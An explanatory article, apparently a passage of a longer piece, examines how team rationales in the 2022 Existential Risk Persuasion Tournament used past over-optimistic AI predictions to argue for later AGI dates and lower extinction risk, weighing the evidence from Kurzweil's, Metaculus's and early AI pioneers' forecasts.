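# How superforecasters argued from past AI hype in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

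## What was the tournament, and what record of its reasoning survives?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of disaster from artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. The rest were experts, most of them specialists in one of the risks.

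The superforecasters expected slower AI progress and less danger from AI than the experts did. Some of the written reasons for expecting slow progress used the argument from failed predictions, which holds that current predictions should be discounted because earlier ones about AI and other technologies were too optimistic. How much this argument explains depends on who made it, which forecasts it supported and how well the published record preserves it.

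### Participants and stages

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead through a series of government-funded forecasting tournaments. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the project selected the top 2% of its forecasters, gave them the name and put them in teams. They had earned it mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved soon enough to be scored. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written jointly with the institute, cautions that there is little evidence that the skill carries over to technical fields such as AI, to distant dates or to unprecedented events.

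The institute's publications disagree about how many superforecasters and experts took part. Williams, in the institute's post on biological risks, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar reverses the two numbers. The institute's working paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, confirms that there were 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

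The organisers found these experts by writing to university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect who volunteered as well as what they knew. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, wrote afterwards that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he had seen only a small part of the tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, quotes his account at length.

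The tournament had four stages. Forecasters worked first alone and then in teams, and the organisers required them to post on the forum during the first team stage. Superforecasters and experts began exchanging arguments only later, after months of work, when posting was voluntary. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. McCluskey recalled 59 questions, of which the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. The dropouts and the division of questions among forecasters help explain why some of the AI forecasts below come from only a handful of people.

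### Prizes and reciprocal scoring

Forecasts of human extinction are hard to reward. If extinction happens, nobody will be alive to receive the reward, and if it doesn't, the organisers can't confirm that until 2100. Three months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments depend on prompt feedback about accuracy, and that existential risk offers very little of it.

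According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers paid participants for arguments that persuaded others, for correct forecasts of smaller events on the way to a catastrophe, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for correctly guessing what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the bonuses for persuasive writing as an experiment in their own right.

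Reciprocal scoring means paying people to predict other people's forecasts. Suppose five forecasters privately put the chance of some disaster by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. The median, or middle value, is 0.5%. If Anna predicts that the median will be 0.6% and Ben predicts 4%, Anna earns the larger reward, and the organisers can pay her the same week. Ben can still give 4% as his own forecast of the disaster.

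Reciprocal scoring relies on the other forecasters trying to be accurate. If they are, anyone predicting their answers has to weigh the same evidence they will, and a careful estimate of the group's view should be close to a careful estimate of the truth. But the method does not protect against a bad argument that most participants accept. If everyone discounts AI forecasts too heavily, a person who sees this must still predict the group's low number to win.

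One of the Forecasting Research Institute's main findings was that the participants who were best at predicting other people's views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This supports the lower estimates only if people who predict their colleagues' views well also predict events well. There is some evidence that they do on short-range questions, but nobody has yet been able to check this for forecasts that span decades.

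### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares the case at hand, and a base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that set. Suppose a household wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready on time. If 15 of the builder's last 20 kitchens ran late, the base rate of lateness is 75%, which is a better starting point than the date in his quotation. But if he hired a second fitter last year and only two of the six kitchens since then ran late, the base rate in this narrower class is 33%. Both figures are correct, and the household cannot tell by arithmetic alone which class the new kitchen belongs to.

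Forecasters in the tournament reasoned well from the past when there were past events to count. For severe natural pandemics, Astral Codex Ten uses several centuries of plagues to estimate a base rate of roughly 20% for the years to 2100. The experts forecast 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and both figures make sense if the historical rate is lowered to account for modern medicine. The two groups also gave similar forecasts on global warming. They disagreed about events with no precedent, including those involving AI, where each forecaster had to choose a reference class before counting anything. For AI, one possible class is past predictions about it, and another is recent results in machine learning.

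### The long-run AI forecasts

Two questions were directly about when very capable AI would arrive. In the Bostrom question (number 51), participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of machine intelligence, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is, loosely, AI that can match people across all intellectual work, but Bostrom would decide the exact standard.

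The advanced AI question (number 44) set out its own standard. It asked for the date of the first single system to meet four criteria:

- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the judges actively try to expose the machine.
- It answers questions competently across many fields of expertise.
- It does well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises.
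- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

Hadshar gives these medians, with the number of people who answered in brackets:

| Group | Bostrom question, 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Advanced AI question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% (27–32) | 2060 (32–34) |
| All experts | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% (12–15) | 2046 (23–24) |
| AI experts only | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% (5) | 2046 (9) |

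The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about timing. Both groups thought AGI was likely by 2100. The AI experts' median probability for 2030 was nine times the superforecasters', but only five AI experts answered, so their median is one person's answer. About thirty superforecasters answered, which makes their figures more stable. Both groups also gave wide 90% intervals on the advanced AI question, from 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and from 2029 to 2100 for the AI experts.

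On the day the tournament closed, the median forecast on the public site Metaculus was 2028 for a weaker standard of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. Hadshar judges the tournament's four criteria to lie between those two standards, so the superforecasters' median of 2060 was at least twenty years later than that of the site's users. It was closer to academic opinion, where three earlier surveys had put an even chance of human-level machine intelligence between 2060 and 2068. Their test was harder, though, because it required machines to beat people at every task.

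The superforecasters and domain experts differed more on risk than on dates. The superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI before 2100 (a world population below 5,000) was 0.38%, and the domain experts' was 3%. The superforecasters expected AI to arrive later, leaving less of the century for things to go wrong, but this does not explain most of their low figure. When asked afterwards to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, they raised their median only to 1%, according to a passage of the working paper quoted by Astral Codex Ten. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, warns that nobody yet knows how to elicit reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, so all these figures could be too high or too low.

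After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked the participants more questions, this time without teamwork or rewards for accuracy. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and the 23 AI experts gave 20%.

The 13% is hard to reconcile with the answers to the Bostrom question. The superforecasters gave 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100, and a straight line between those figures gives about 42% for 2070, three times as high. Part of the difference comes from the survey's definition, which counted AI as general only if cheap systems could fully replace human labour or if AI transformed the world to a comparable degree. Bostrom might well declare AGI before that point.

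Definitions do not explain every inconsistency in the forecasts, though. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, yet about 38% agreed in the same survey that AGI would arise within the next fifty years, a deadline only two years later. Their median probability of explosive economic growth (a year in which world output exceeds every earlier year's by more than 15%) was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If the same 78 people answered both questions, some of them must have given the longer period the lower probability.

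Hadshar calls the forecasters' views inconsistent and observes that people gave later dates when asked about AGI directly than when asked indirectly. The superforecasters therefore had no single timeline for the argument from failed predictions to explain. A team's reason for its answer on the advanced AI question supports a median of 2060, but may not be the reason for the 13%.

### What the published rationales can support

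For each question, the teams had to write a team rationale summarizing the main arguments their members had made. Hadshar condensed these into a list of arguments for shorter and longer timelines, and quoted passages from the rationales in footnotes, each with a question number and a team number. The quoted teams are numbered from 336 to 344. Most of the tournament's publicly available reasoning about AI timelines comes from those footnotes.

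Each team's writer decided which of the members' thoughts to include and how to word them, and Hadshar then decided what to quote. The footnotes mark two passages from team 341 on the Bostrom question as "incorrectly tagged", because they were labelled as reasons for lower forecasts but give reasons for higher ones. No passage includes the name of the person who made the point, that person's forecast or the number of members who agreed.

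Readers also cannot tell from the team numbers whether a passage came from superforecasters. Before the tournament closed, the organisers had brought superforecasters and experts into the same discussions, and McCluskey describes arguing with both. The footnotes do not list who belonged to which team. Team 341's rationale on the advanced AI question, for example, distinguishes a few members who expected advanced AI within about a decade from others who took a longer view, partly because of past over-optimism, but it does not identify which of them were experts. Such a passage is evidence that somebody on the team made the argument, but it is not enough to credit the argument to "the superforecasters".

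A rationale does not represent the views of its whole team either. Team 336's rationale on the Bostrom question includes the warning that "the majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". The teams were summarising disagreements, and several set out the case against their own median forecast. The prizes may also have shaped the writing, because someone paid to persuade has a reason to give the argument most likely to move a reader, which may not be the one that settled the writer's own forecast.

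The best evidence that superforecasters in particular held the view is McCluskey's account, reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, which says "many superforecasters" suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. McCluskey took part as a superforecaster himself, so he was in a position to know whom he was arguing with. But he was describing, from memory, opponents he had failed to convince. He had also seen only part of the tournament, and his "many" is imprecise.

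Forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022, before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November brought AI to wide public attention. The teams knew about the systems that came just before ChatGPT. Team 341 cited the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA, the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and Gato, a single model trained on many different tasks. The survey after the tournament began before ChatGPT's release and ended after it, so some respondents may have already used ChatGPT.

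## How did the rationales argue from failed predictions?

Teams 336, 337, 340, 341 and 342, five of the nine that Hadshar quotes, argued from failed predictions. Most of the passages are a sentence or two long. Some writers distrusted the dates people had set for AI, or forecasts about technology of any kind. Others distrusted AI specialists, one well-known individual, or the forecasters on Metaculus. Team 343 also drew on AI's past, but it argued that earlier methods had stalled, which can happen without a failed prediction.

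The passages answer the advanced AI question, the Bostrom question and the extinction question (number 4), on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 or 2100. AGI's arrival date matters to the extinction question because, as team 341 wrote, a disaster on that scale would probably require AGI, not the AI of 2022.

### Missed dates for AI

On the extinction question, team 337 described a disagreement between "optimists" and "pessimists". The optimists, who expected humanity to survive, doubted that AI would develop as fast as the pessimists expected and questioned whether it would ever reach AGI. They pointed out that "AI development has missed forecast attainment points before", meaning that AI had not reached some predicted abilities by the dates forecast. In the other passages, an "optimistic" prediction is one that puts a technology's arrival too early.

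On the advanced AI question, Team 337 wrote that predictions about AI in particular had leaned towards optimism. As evidence, it cited the list of past and current predictions in Wikipedia's article on progress in AI. It also linked to an April 2010 copy of Wikipedia's article on *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for putting dates on future advances in computing. The link went to the section on what Kurzweil expected by 2019.

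Of the quoted passages on failed predictions, only team 337's included references, so it is the easiest to check. The copy of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 dates from 2010, so nobody could have rewritten them to fit what happened, but it also can't show whether they came true. The team's members must have judged that themselves or relied on a source they didn't cite.

Team 336 also cited Kurzweil, writing that there had been "previous bold claims on impending AGI (Kurzweil for example) that didn't pan out". The same sentence appears in its rationales on the extinction question and on the Bostrom question, so the repetition is not additional evidence. In this passage, the team names no other failed claim and doesn't say what dates Kurzweil predicted or how far he missed them.

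Team 341 looked further back on the advanced AI question. Members who forecast later dates told colleagues who relied on the newest models that the idea of AI was about 75 years old, and that those years had produced "many optimistic predictions" that "failed to account for potential challenges". Hadshar lists this as a counterargument to the claim that recent progress is impressive.

Unlike the Kurzweil example, this passage explains why the predictions failed. If forecasters usually go wrong by overlooking obstacles, they could easily do so again, because people in 2022 couldn't list difficulties that nobody had yet met. But the explanation is only a phrase long, and the passage gives no example of a prediction that failed this way.

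Both camps in team 341 accepted that the new models were impressive. They disagreed about how much weight to give AI's longer record compared with its recent one.

### Optimism about technology in general

Team 337 also made a broader claim on the advanced AI question, writing that past predictions about present technology, including those about AI, had generally been too optimistic about the pace of progress. On the Bostrom question it went further, writing that "more often than not predictions of the future tend to be wildly optimistic". This widens the reference class from predictions about AI to predictions about technology and then to predictions about the future in general, which adds more cases but makes them less similar to the one being forecast.

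Hadshar records the forecasts that the argument supported for only one of these passages, the Bostrom passage. They were close to 0% by 2030, 15% to 40% by 2050, and around 70% by 2100. The table lists them beside the group medians.

| Forecast that Bostrom will affirm AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 337, arguing from over-optimistic predictions | Close to 0% | 15–40% | About 70% |
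| Superforecasters' median | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts' median | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% |

Team 337's figures are close to the superforecasters' medians, and the top of its range for 2050 is only six percentage points below the AI experts' median. The argument accompanied a belief that AGI would come late in the century. On the extinction question, some members of the same team went much further and used the missed dates of past AI predictions to question whether AGI would arrive at all.

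Even here, nobody can tell how much the argument lowered the forecasts. The team wrote only that probabilities at the lower end were "probably worth taking into consideration". It did not record what its members would have forecast without the argument, and they may have chosen the same numbers for other reasons.

Forecasts on this question also varied widely between teams. Someone on team 344 argued for 55% by 2030 and 100% by both 2050 and 2100, reasoning that the most likely thing to stop AGI from arriving was a catastrophe unrelated to AI that set humanity back by years or decades.

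### Distrust of the people predicting

Three teams argued against trusting the people who made the predictions. Team 340, on the extinction question, wrote that "AI experts and enthusiasts" had a record of erring towards extreme optimism, and concluded that their predictions "should be taken with a grain of salt, as should all expert forecasts". The passage treats experts and enthusiasts together, though one group could have a much worse record than the other.

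A rule that discounts all expert forecasts would also weaken the case for long timelines, because forecasters on that side relied on experts too. Team 341 wrote that many experts thought current methods would never produce AGI, and team 342 wrote that some experts saw fundamental limits in deep learning, the technique behind the AI systems of 2022, in which large neural networks learn from data.

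Team 342's rationale on the extinction question was inconsistent about expertise. It cites experts on the limits of deep learning, but it also refers to a "lack of real experts" in the field and concludes that people who expect AGI sooner deserve less weight. If the field has no real experts, people who expect AGI later have no more authority than those who expect it soon.

The same team singled out Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity. According to the rationale, Chris Fong and SnapDragon thought his views should not carry much weight because he was extremely confident, made unsubstantiated claims and had "a track record of incorrect predictions". It is unclear from the rationale whether the two critics were members of the team. Only the last complaint is an argument from failed predictions, and the quotation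 includes no example of one. Even a well-documented list of failed predictions would count mainly against Yudkowsky and do little to weaken an early date that someone else had reached by a different method.

Team 341 made a more general point on the advanced AI question, citing "the optimism that experts in a field typically have" about how quickly it will develop. The team offered no evidence for this. Someone who believes that specialists are habitually too optimistic can attribute the fourteen-year gap between the median dates of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters to the experts' bias, without examining their reasons for the earlier date.

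Team 343 came close to the same argument by citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had written an essay on why deep learning technologists were so overconfident. According to the team's summary, the two thought that expectations were often too aggressive and that even the best systems were still highly specialised. Hadshar lists the passage under the difficulty of building general systems, which seems right because the summary mentions no past prediction and is based on what the systems of 2022 could do.

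### The case against Metaculus

Metaculus forecasts were a problem for anyone arguing for long timelines. Team 341 noted on the advanced AI question that Metaculus's median date for AGI was 2043. The tournament's criteria were easier to meet, so Metaculus users would presumably have given them an earlier date. Specialists' optimism could not fully explain these early dates, since Metaculus collects forecasts from the public.

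Team 337 answered by applying the argument from failed predictions to Metaculus itself. It wrote that "it has been argued" that the site, too, was biased towards optimism about technology, and cited a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that examined the site's AI questions after they had resolved. This was a better kind of evidence than a list of famous mistakes, because a set of resolved questions includes successes as well as failures. But the team was reporting someone else's conclusion and did not explicitly endorse it.

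Team 341 rejected the Metaculus date for a different reason. It thought the site's users were underestimating how hard it would be for one system to do several difficult tasks when AI had managed almost none of them so far. This objection does not depend on the site's past accuracy. Team 341 wrote in the same rationale that Metaculus had "a solid track record of accuracy" and gave this as a reason to take its early dates seriously.

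The two teams therefore disagreed about a fact that anyone could check by scoring the resolved questions. If the users had been accurate, team 337's objection would fail, but team 341's would be unaffected.

### Methods that stalled

On the advanced AI question, Team 343 argued that earlier approaches to machine learning had dramatically expanded what computers could do, "only to run up against the limits" of those approaches. A forecaster who extends the current trend will miss such a limit, because the trend shows no sign of slowing until the limit is near.

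The team put the point in terms of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The point at which it stops accelerating is the inflection point. In the commonest version, the logistic curve, a score that starts at 1 and initially doubles about once a year follows the formula

score after *t* years = *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1) × 2^(−*t*)),

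where *L* is the ceiling. Suppose one method has a ceiling of 1,000 and another has a ceiling of 10,000. After five years their scores are about 31 and 32, which is too small a difference to notice in noisy data. The first method passes its inflection point in about the tenth year and the second in about the thirteenth. By the end of the twelfth year their scores are roughly 800 and 2,900. Someone who had only the first five years of data could not have told which method would stall first.

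This is a sound reason to distrust a simple extrapolation, but it does not by itself support a late date for AGI. A forecaster who cannot locate the inflection point cannot tell whether the method will stall next year or reach human-level performance well before it stalls. The argument supports a wider range of dates, with more probability on late ones than the extrapolation would give. To conclude that deep learning would stall before AGI, team 343 needed to add that earlier methods had stalled and that deep learning resembled them in the relevant way.

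Team 343 applied similar reasoning to biological anchors, a method developed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, then forecast when somebody would be able to afford it. The team objected that her method assumes "no major further bottlenecks are lurking". This resembles team 341's point about overlooked challenges, but it criticises an assumption in one forecast and does not require earlier forecasts to have failed.

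### Replies in the same rationales

Several teams also recorded evidence that forecasters had underestimated AI. Team 343 used the history of AI to argue for both later and earlier dates on the same question. Its reasons for an earlier date included the "recent track record of ML [machine learning] research of reaching milestones faster than expected". It wrote that researchers had repeatedly defined tasks that seemed impossible and then achieved them within a decade or two. If that pattern held, a system meeting the four criteria might appear as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s.

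On question 3, about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, team 343 suggested how both readings of the record might be right. It noted that AI built for particular domains had often advanced faster than experts predicted, but that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI". People may have set their dates for general intelligence too early and their dates for particular tasks too late. If so, a forecast depends heavily on which record the forecaster uses. The advanced AI question falls between the two, since it requires a single general system but defines it by four specific tests. No one in the quoted passages works out which record should count for more in such a case.

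In its reply on the extinction question, Team 344 cited four systems from the tournament year or shortly before it: PaLM, a large language model from Google; Minerva, a version of PaLM trained to solve math problems; AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs; and Imagen, a Google image generator. The writer thought most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have given very low odds to any of these abilities arriving by 2022. After such surprises, the writer argued, "one would have to be very confident on their model of general intelligence" to claim that AGI was still far off.

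The passage uses "to me" and "I think", so it appears to be one member's comment, copied into the rationale rather than summarized. It is a guess about what researchers would have predicted, not a prediction anyone had made. In that respect, it is no better as evidence than team 336's unspecified "bold claims".

Team 341 pointed to AGI forecasts that had recently moved to earlier dates. On the advanced AI question, it reported that the Metaculus median for the weaker standard of AGI had moved six years earlier during 2022, and that Gato had surprised the site's users. On the Bostrom question, it reported that the AGI median had fallen by fifteen years in recent months, to 2042. According to Hadshar, Cotra also changed her median date for transformative AI between 2020 and 2022, from 2050 to 2040.

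These changes show that the speed of progress had surprised well-informed people, but the new dates were still forecasts and could also be wrong. Someone who suspected hype could even have taken a fifteen-year shift within months as evidence of excitement. Team 343's milestones are stronger evidence because AI systems had already achieved them.

One of team 341's examples also overstates how much forecasts had changed. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, who gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2061, 45 years away. Its newer survey gave 2059, 37 years away. The team described this as a timeline that had become eight years shorter in six years, but six of those eight years were just the time between the surveys. The predicted date had moved only two years earlier.

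Teams 336 and 337 used Kurzweil as their example of a failed forecaster, while team 341 cited him, along with Cotra, as someone who had studied the subject at length and whose early date deserved some deference. In the passages quoted, none of the three teams compared his predictions with what happened.

Members also drew opposite conclusions from the long history of computing, depending on whether they looked at what people had predicted or at what machines could do. Some of team 341 saw decades of failed predictions, while team 339 wrote on the extinction question that AI research had been "massively successful over the past several decades" and showed no clear signs of slowing. On question 3, some members of team 337 cited 78 years of improvement in data processing. They thought that if even a fraction of that improvement continued, computers would be far more powerful within a couple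 of decades.

Team 337 wrote that past predictions about technology had been too optimistic, but added that "this is not always the case". Since not all predictions fail, a forecaster needs to know what proportion do, and usually by how much, to decide how far to adjust a new one. None of the quoted passages gives either figure. The teams asked for "less weight" or "a grain of salt" without saying how large the adjustment should be.

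### Other reasons for long timelines

In the post on AI risk, Hadshar lists the poor forecasting record on advanced AI as one of three main arguments that it would not arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. The other two were that progress might need new breakthroughs and that attackers might exploit weaknesses in AI systems. In the timelines post, Hadshar quotes a wider range of reasons. The table shows how many teams Hadshar quotes for each reason across the AI questions, including those on computing power (question 45) and spending on it (question 46).

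| Reason for a later date or a lower probability | Teams quoted | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a breakthrough beyond larger models | 7 (336, 337, 338, 340, 341, 342, 344) | 3, 4, 44, 51 |
| Earlier predictions were too optimistic | 5 (336, 337, 340, 341, 342) | 4, 44, 51 |
| One system must do many different things | 4 (336, 338, 341, 343) | 44 |
| A catastrophe stops research | 3 (338, 343, 344) | 44, 51 |
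| Unforeseen obstacles appear | 2 (343, 344) | 44, 51 |
| Training data run short | 2 (340, 341) | 44, 51 |
| Spending on computing cannot keep growing | 2 (338, 341) | 45, 46 |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | 2 (336, 344) | 44, 45 |
| War halts progress | 1 (339) | 51 |
| Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems | 1 (341) | 3, 4 |

By this count, the argument from failed predictions was the second most widespread reason. But the count scores a team with one dismissive sentence the same as a team with a long discussion. Teams 338, 339 and 344 may also have used the argument in parts of their rationales that Hadshar did not quote.

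Teams cited the need for a breakthrough more often than failed predictions, and explained it in more detail. Forecasters who disagreed relied on the scaling hypothesis, the view that existing methods will produce AGI given enough computing power and data. Team 337 recorded the opinion that current research was "a dead end for AGI", and team 340 expected at least one paradigm shift, and probably a few, at unpredictable times. Team 336 thought some bottlenecks would probably remain despite more computing power and data, but noted that AI might not have to overcome all of them for Bostrom to affirm AGI this century. None of these claims about how AI works depends on an earlier prediction having failed.

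Some of the objections on generality came from the wording of the advanced AI question. Team 336 doubted that any developer would set out to build a system with exactly the four abilities it required, so they might all appear together only in a more capable system. Even then, its makers might not bother to show that it could play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Team 338 also suggested that researchers might choose another game. A forecaster persuaded by this would give a later date for the question than for the arrival of AI with that level of ability. Team 336 also cited Gato as proof that one system could handle diverse tasks, to counter the broader doubt about generality.

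Team 341 argued that most human behaviour had never been digitised, so for most problems there would be no data to train a system on. Team 340 added that existing systems did well only where large, reliable datasets were available.

Team 341 argued that spending on the largest training runs could not keep growing at its past rate. It took the trend from a note by AI Impacts and extended it from 2018, which put the cost of a single run at $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budget of even the biggest companies. Team 338 similarly criticized colleagues who projected the growth of computing power directly, because part of that growth had come from budgets that could not keep rising at the same rate.

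The rationales gave less attention to political reasons. Team 336 mentioned possible legislation or a public backlash if people came to fear AI, and team 344 mentioned deliberate attempts to slow its development. Team 339 thought war might halt progress but an arms race could speed it up. Team 336 also passed on an idea it credited to Bostrom, that humanity might be living in a simulation run by an AI that would prevent people from building another.

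On the extinction question, teams also gave reasons that had nothing to do with dates. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, seven teams argued that it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone or that remote communities would survive, while four argued from failed predictions. Team 339 thought the difficulty of killing so many people was perhaps the most common argument.

Among respondents to a survey after the tournament, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% for AI experts and 0.225% for superforecasters, a ratio of about nine. When both groups assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, the medians were 6% and 1%, a ratio of six, so different expectations about when AGI would arrive accounted for only a small part of the disagreement.

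Forecasters also seem to have made little use of the argument when they had a recent trend to work from. For the question on the cost of the largest training runs, the institute's working paper lists six reasons for low forecasts, and the failure of earlier predictions is not among them. Forecasters argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that growth in costs could not last, and that companies were cutting budgets. They also argued that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth of models, that a shortage of data would keep language models small, and that developers might not publish their most expensive experiments.

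## Was the record of AI prediction as poor as the rationales said?

The teams that argued from failed predictions were right that, since the 1950s, people had repeatedly set dates for human-level AI that passed without it. But the sources team 337 cited gave weaker support than its wording suggested, and the most recent forecasts of AI test scores were far too low.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

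Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2019. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, organised volunteers to grade them. He split the predictions into 105 statements and asked the volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false, based on the world as it was in 2019. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned a total of 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement.

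The volunteers rated 12% of the predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* They could not decide on the other 10% (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Kurzweil had done better over a shorter period. When Armstrong ran a similar exercise on the predictions for 2009, about half were right and half were wrong.

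Few of the clearest failures were about AI. The volunteers agreed perfectly on only five statements, all false and about virtual reality or the illusion of being in the same room as a distant person. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. The statements with the best average ratings, which Armstrong listed in *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*, were not about AI either. In these, Kurzweil correctly predicted that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite near-unbreakable encryption.

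The percentages also depend on how the grader divides the text into predictions. A comment about the earlier grading, posted under *Assessing Kurzweil the results*, pointed out that Kurzweil and Armstrong had counted his predictions differently, and that readers could disagree about whether "X is Y" means always, usually or at least once. If a book makes one wrong assumption about virtual reality and draws ten conclusions from it, someone who grades the conclusions separately will count ten failures.

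The grading supports team 337's use of Kurzweil as an example, but not team 336's, which was about failed claims about AGI. Kurzweil's best-known date for human-level machine intelligence was 2029, the year by which he expected a computer to pass the Turing test (Armstrong and Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI*, 2012). That date was still about seven years away when the tournament closed.

Some of the false predictions may also have been early rather than wrong. Readers of the grading suggested that most of what Kurzweil had expected by 2009 was true by 2019. His predictions for 2019 would then come true around 2029 if he was always ten years early, or around 2039 if he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. In 2022 nobody could tell which date was closer, or whether many of the predictions would never come true.

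Team 337's other example was Wikipedia's list of AI predictions. The list cannot show how often predictions fail, because people tend to remember and repeat the spectacularly wrong ones.

### The Metaculus questions

Team 337 cited an Effective Altruism Forum post against Metaculus. For that post, an analyst collected all 259 of the site's questions on AI. He used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid counting forecasts that users made when the answer was already obvious.

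Forty-one of the questions were about when something would happen, and only seven of those had resolved. Six of the seven events had come earlier than the community's median date. This sample could make the forecasters look too cautious, because questions about dates resolve when the event happens, so early events enter the sample first. The analyst therefore went back to all 41 questions and checked how likely the community had thought each event was to happen by the time of the analysis.

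| Forecast chance that the event would already have happened | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The forecasts implied that at least four or five of the seven events in the bottom two rows would happen, and three did. Users argued that a fourth should have counted, which would remove most of the gap.

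The yes-or-no questions provide the best evidence for team 337. Forty-one of them asked whether some development would occur by a set date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of these developments would occur, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been accurate and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. But the questions were probably not independent, since a slow few months for AI would affect many of them at once. This makes a low total more likely to arise by chance than the calculation suggests.

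On sixteen questions, forecasters had to predict a number, such as how many papers researchers would publish on a topic. The analyst found no bias in either direction on these questions. Eight results pointed to faster or less safe progress than the community expected, and eight to slower or safer progress. But the forecasters were far too confident. Only two of the sixteen results fell within the middle half of the community's forecast range, when about half should have.

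Some of the misses had little to do with technical difficulty. On some tasks, scores did not improve because apparently nobody had tried to improve them. In another case, a system had met the technical requirements, but its developers had not submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required.

The analyst found weak evidence of a bias towards expecting AI developments too soon. Team 337 was right about the direction of the bias, but it didn't mention that the evidence was weak, and it extended a finding about AI to technology in general. The yes-or-no questions had all run for less than a year, half of them for 77 days or less, so they provide little evidence about whether Metaculus's date of 2043 for AGI was too early.

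Many questions had also passed their closing dates without anyone deciding the answer. One person who had written many of them promised to settle up to 40 but never did. Unresolved questions limited later studies too. Of the 111 questions on AI progress that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, only 69 had clear answers when Prieto (2023) analysed them.

### What Simon and Minsky predicted

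The best-known failed predictions about AI come from two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many early predictions to their original sources so that he could read them in context. He was then advising Open Philanthropy on when advanced AI might arrive. The main predictions were these:

- In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. He also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in the "visible future", without giving a date.
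- In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".
- In 1961, Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33, and he died in 2016.
- In 1967, Minsky wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

Muehlhauser thinks that people exaggerate some of these claims. Simon's 1960 sentence comes from a passage about which jobs would remain for people, and he listed several, including operating earth-moving equipment and providing services face to face. This context weakens the prediction less than Muehlhauser suggests, because Simon was distinguishing what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do. His claim about ability was still wrong by 1980.

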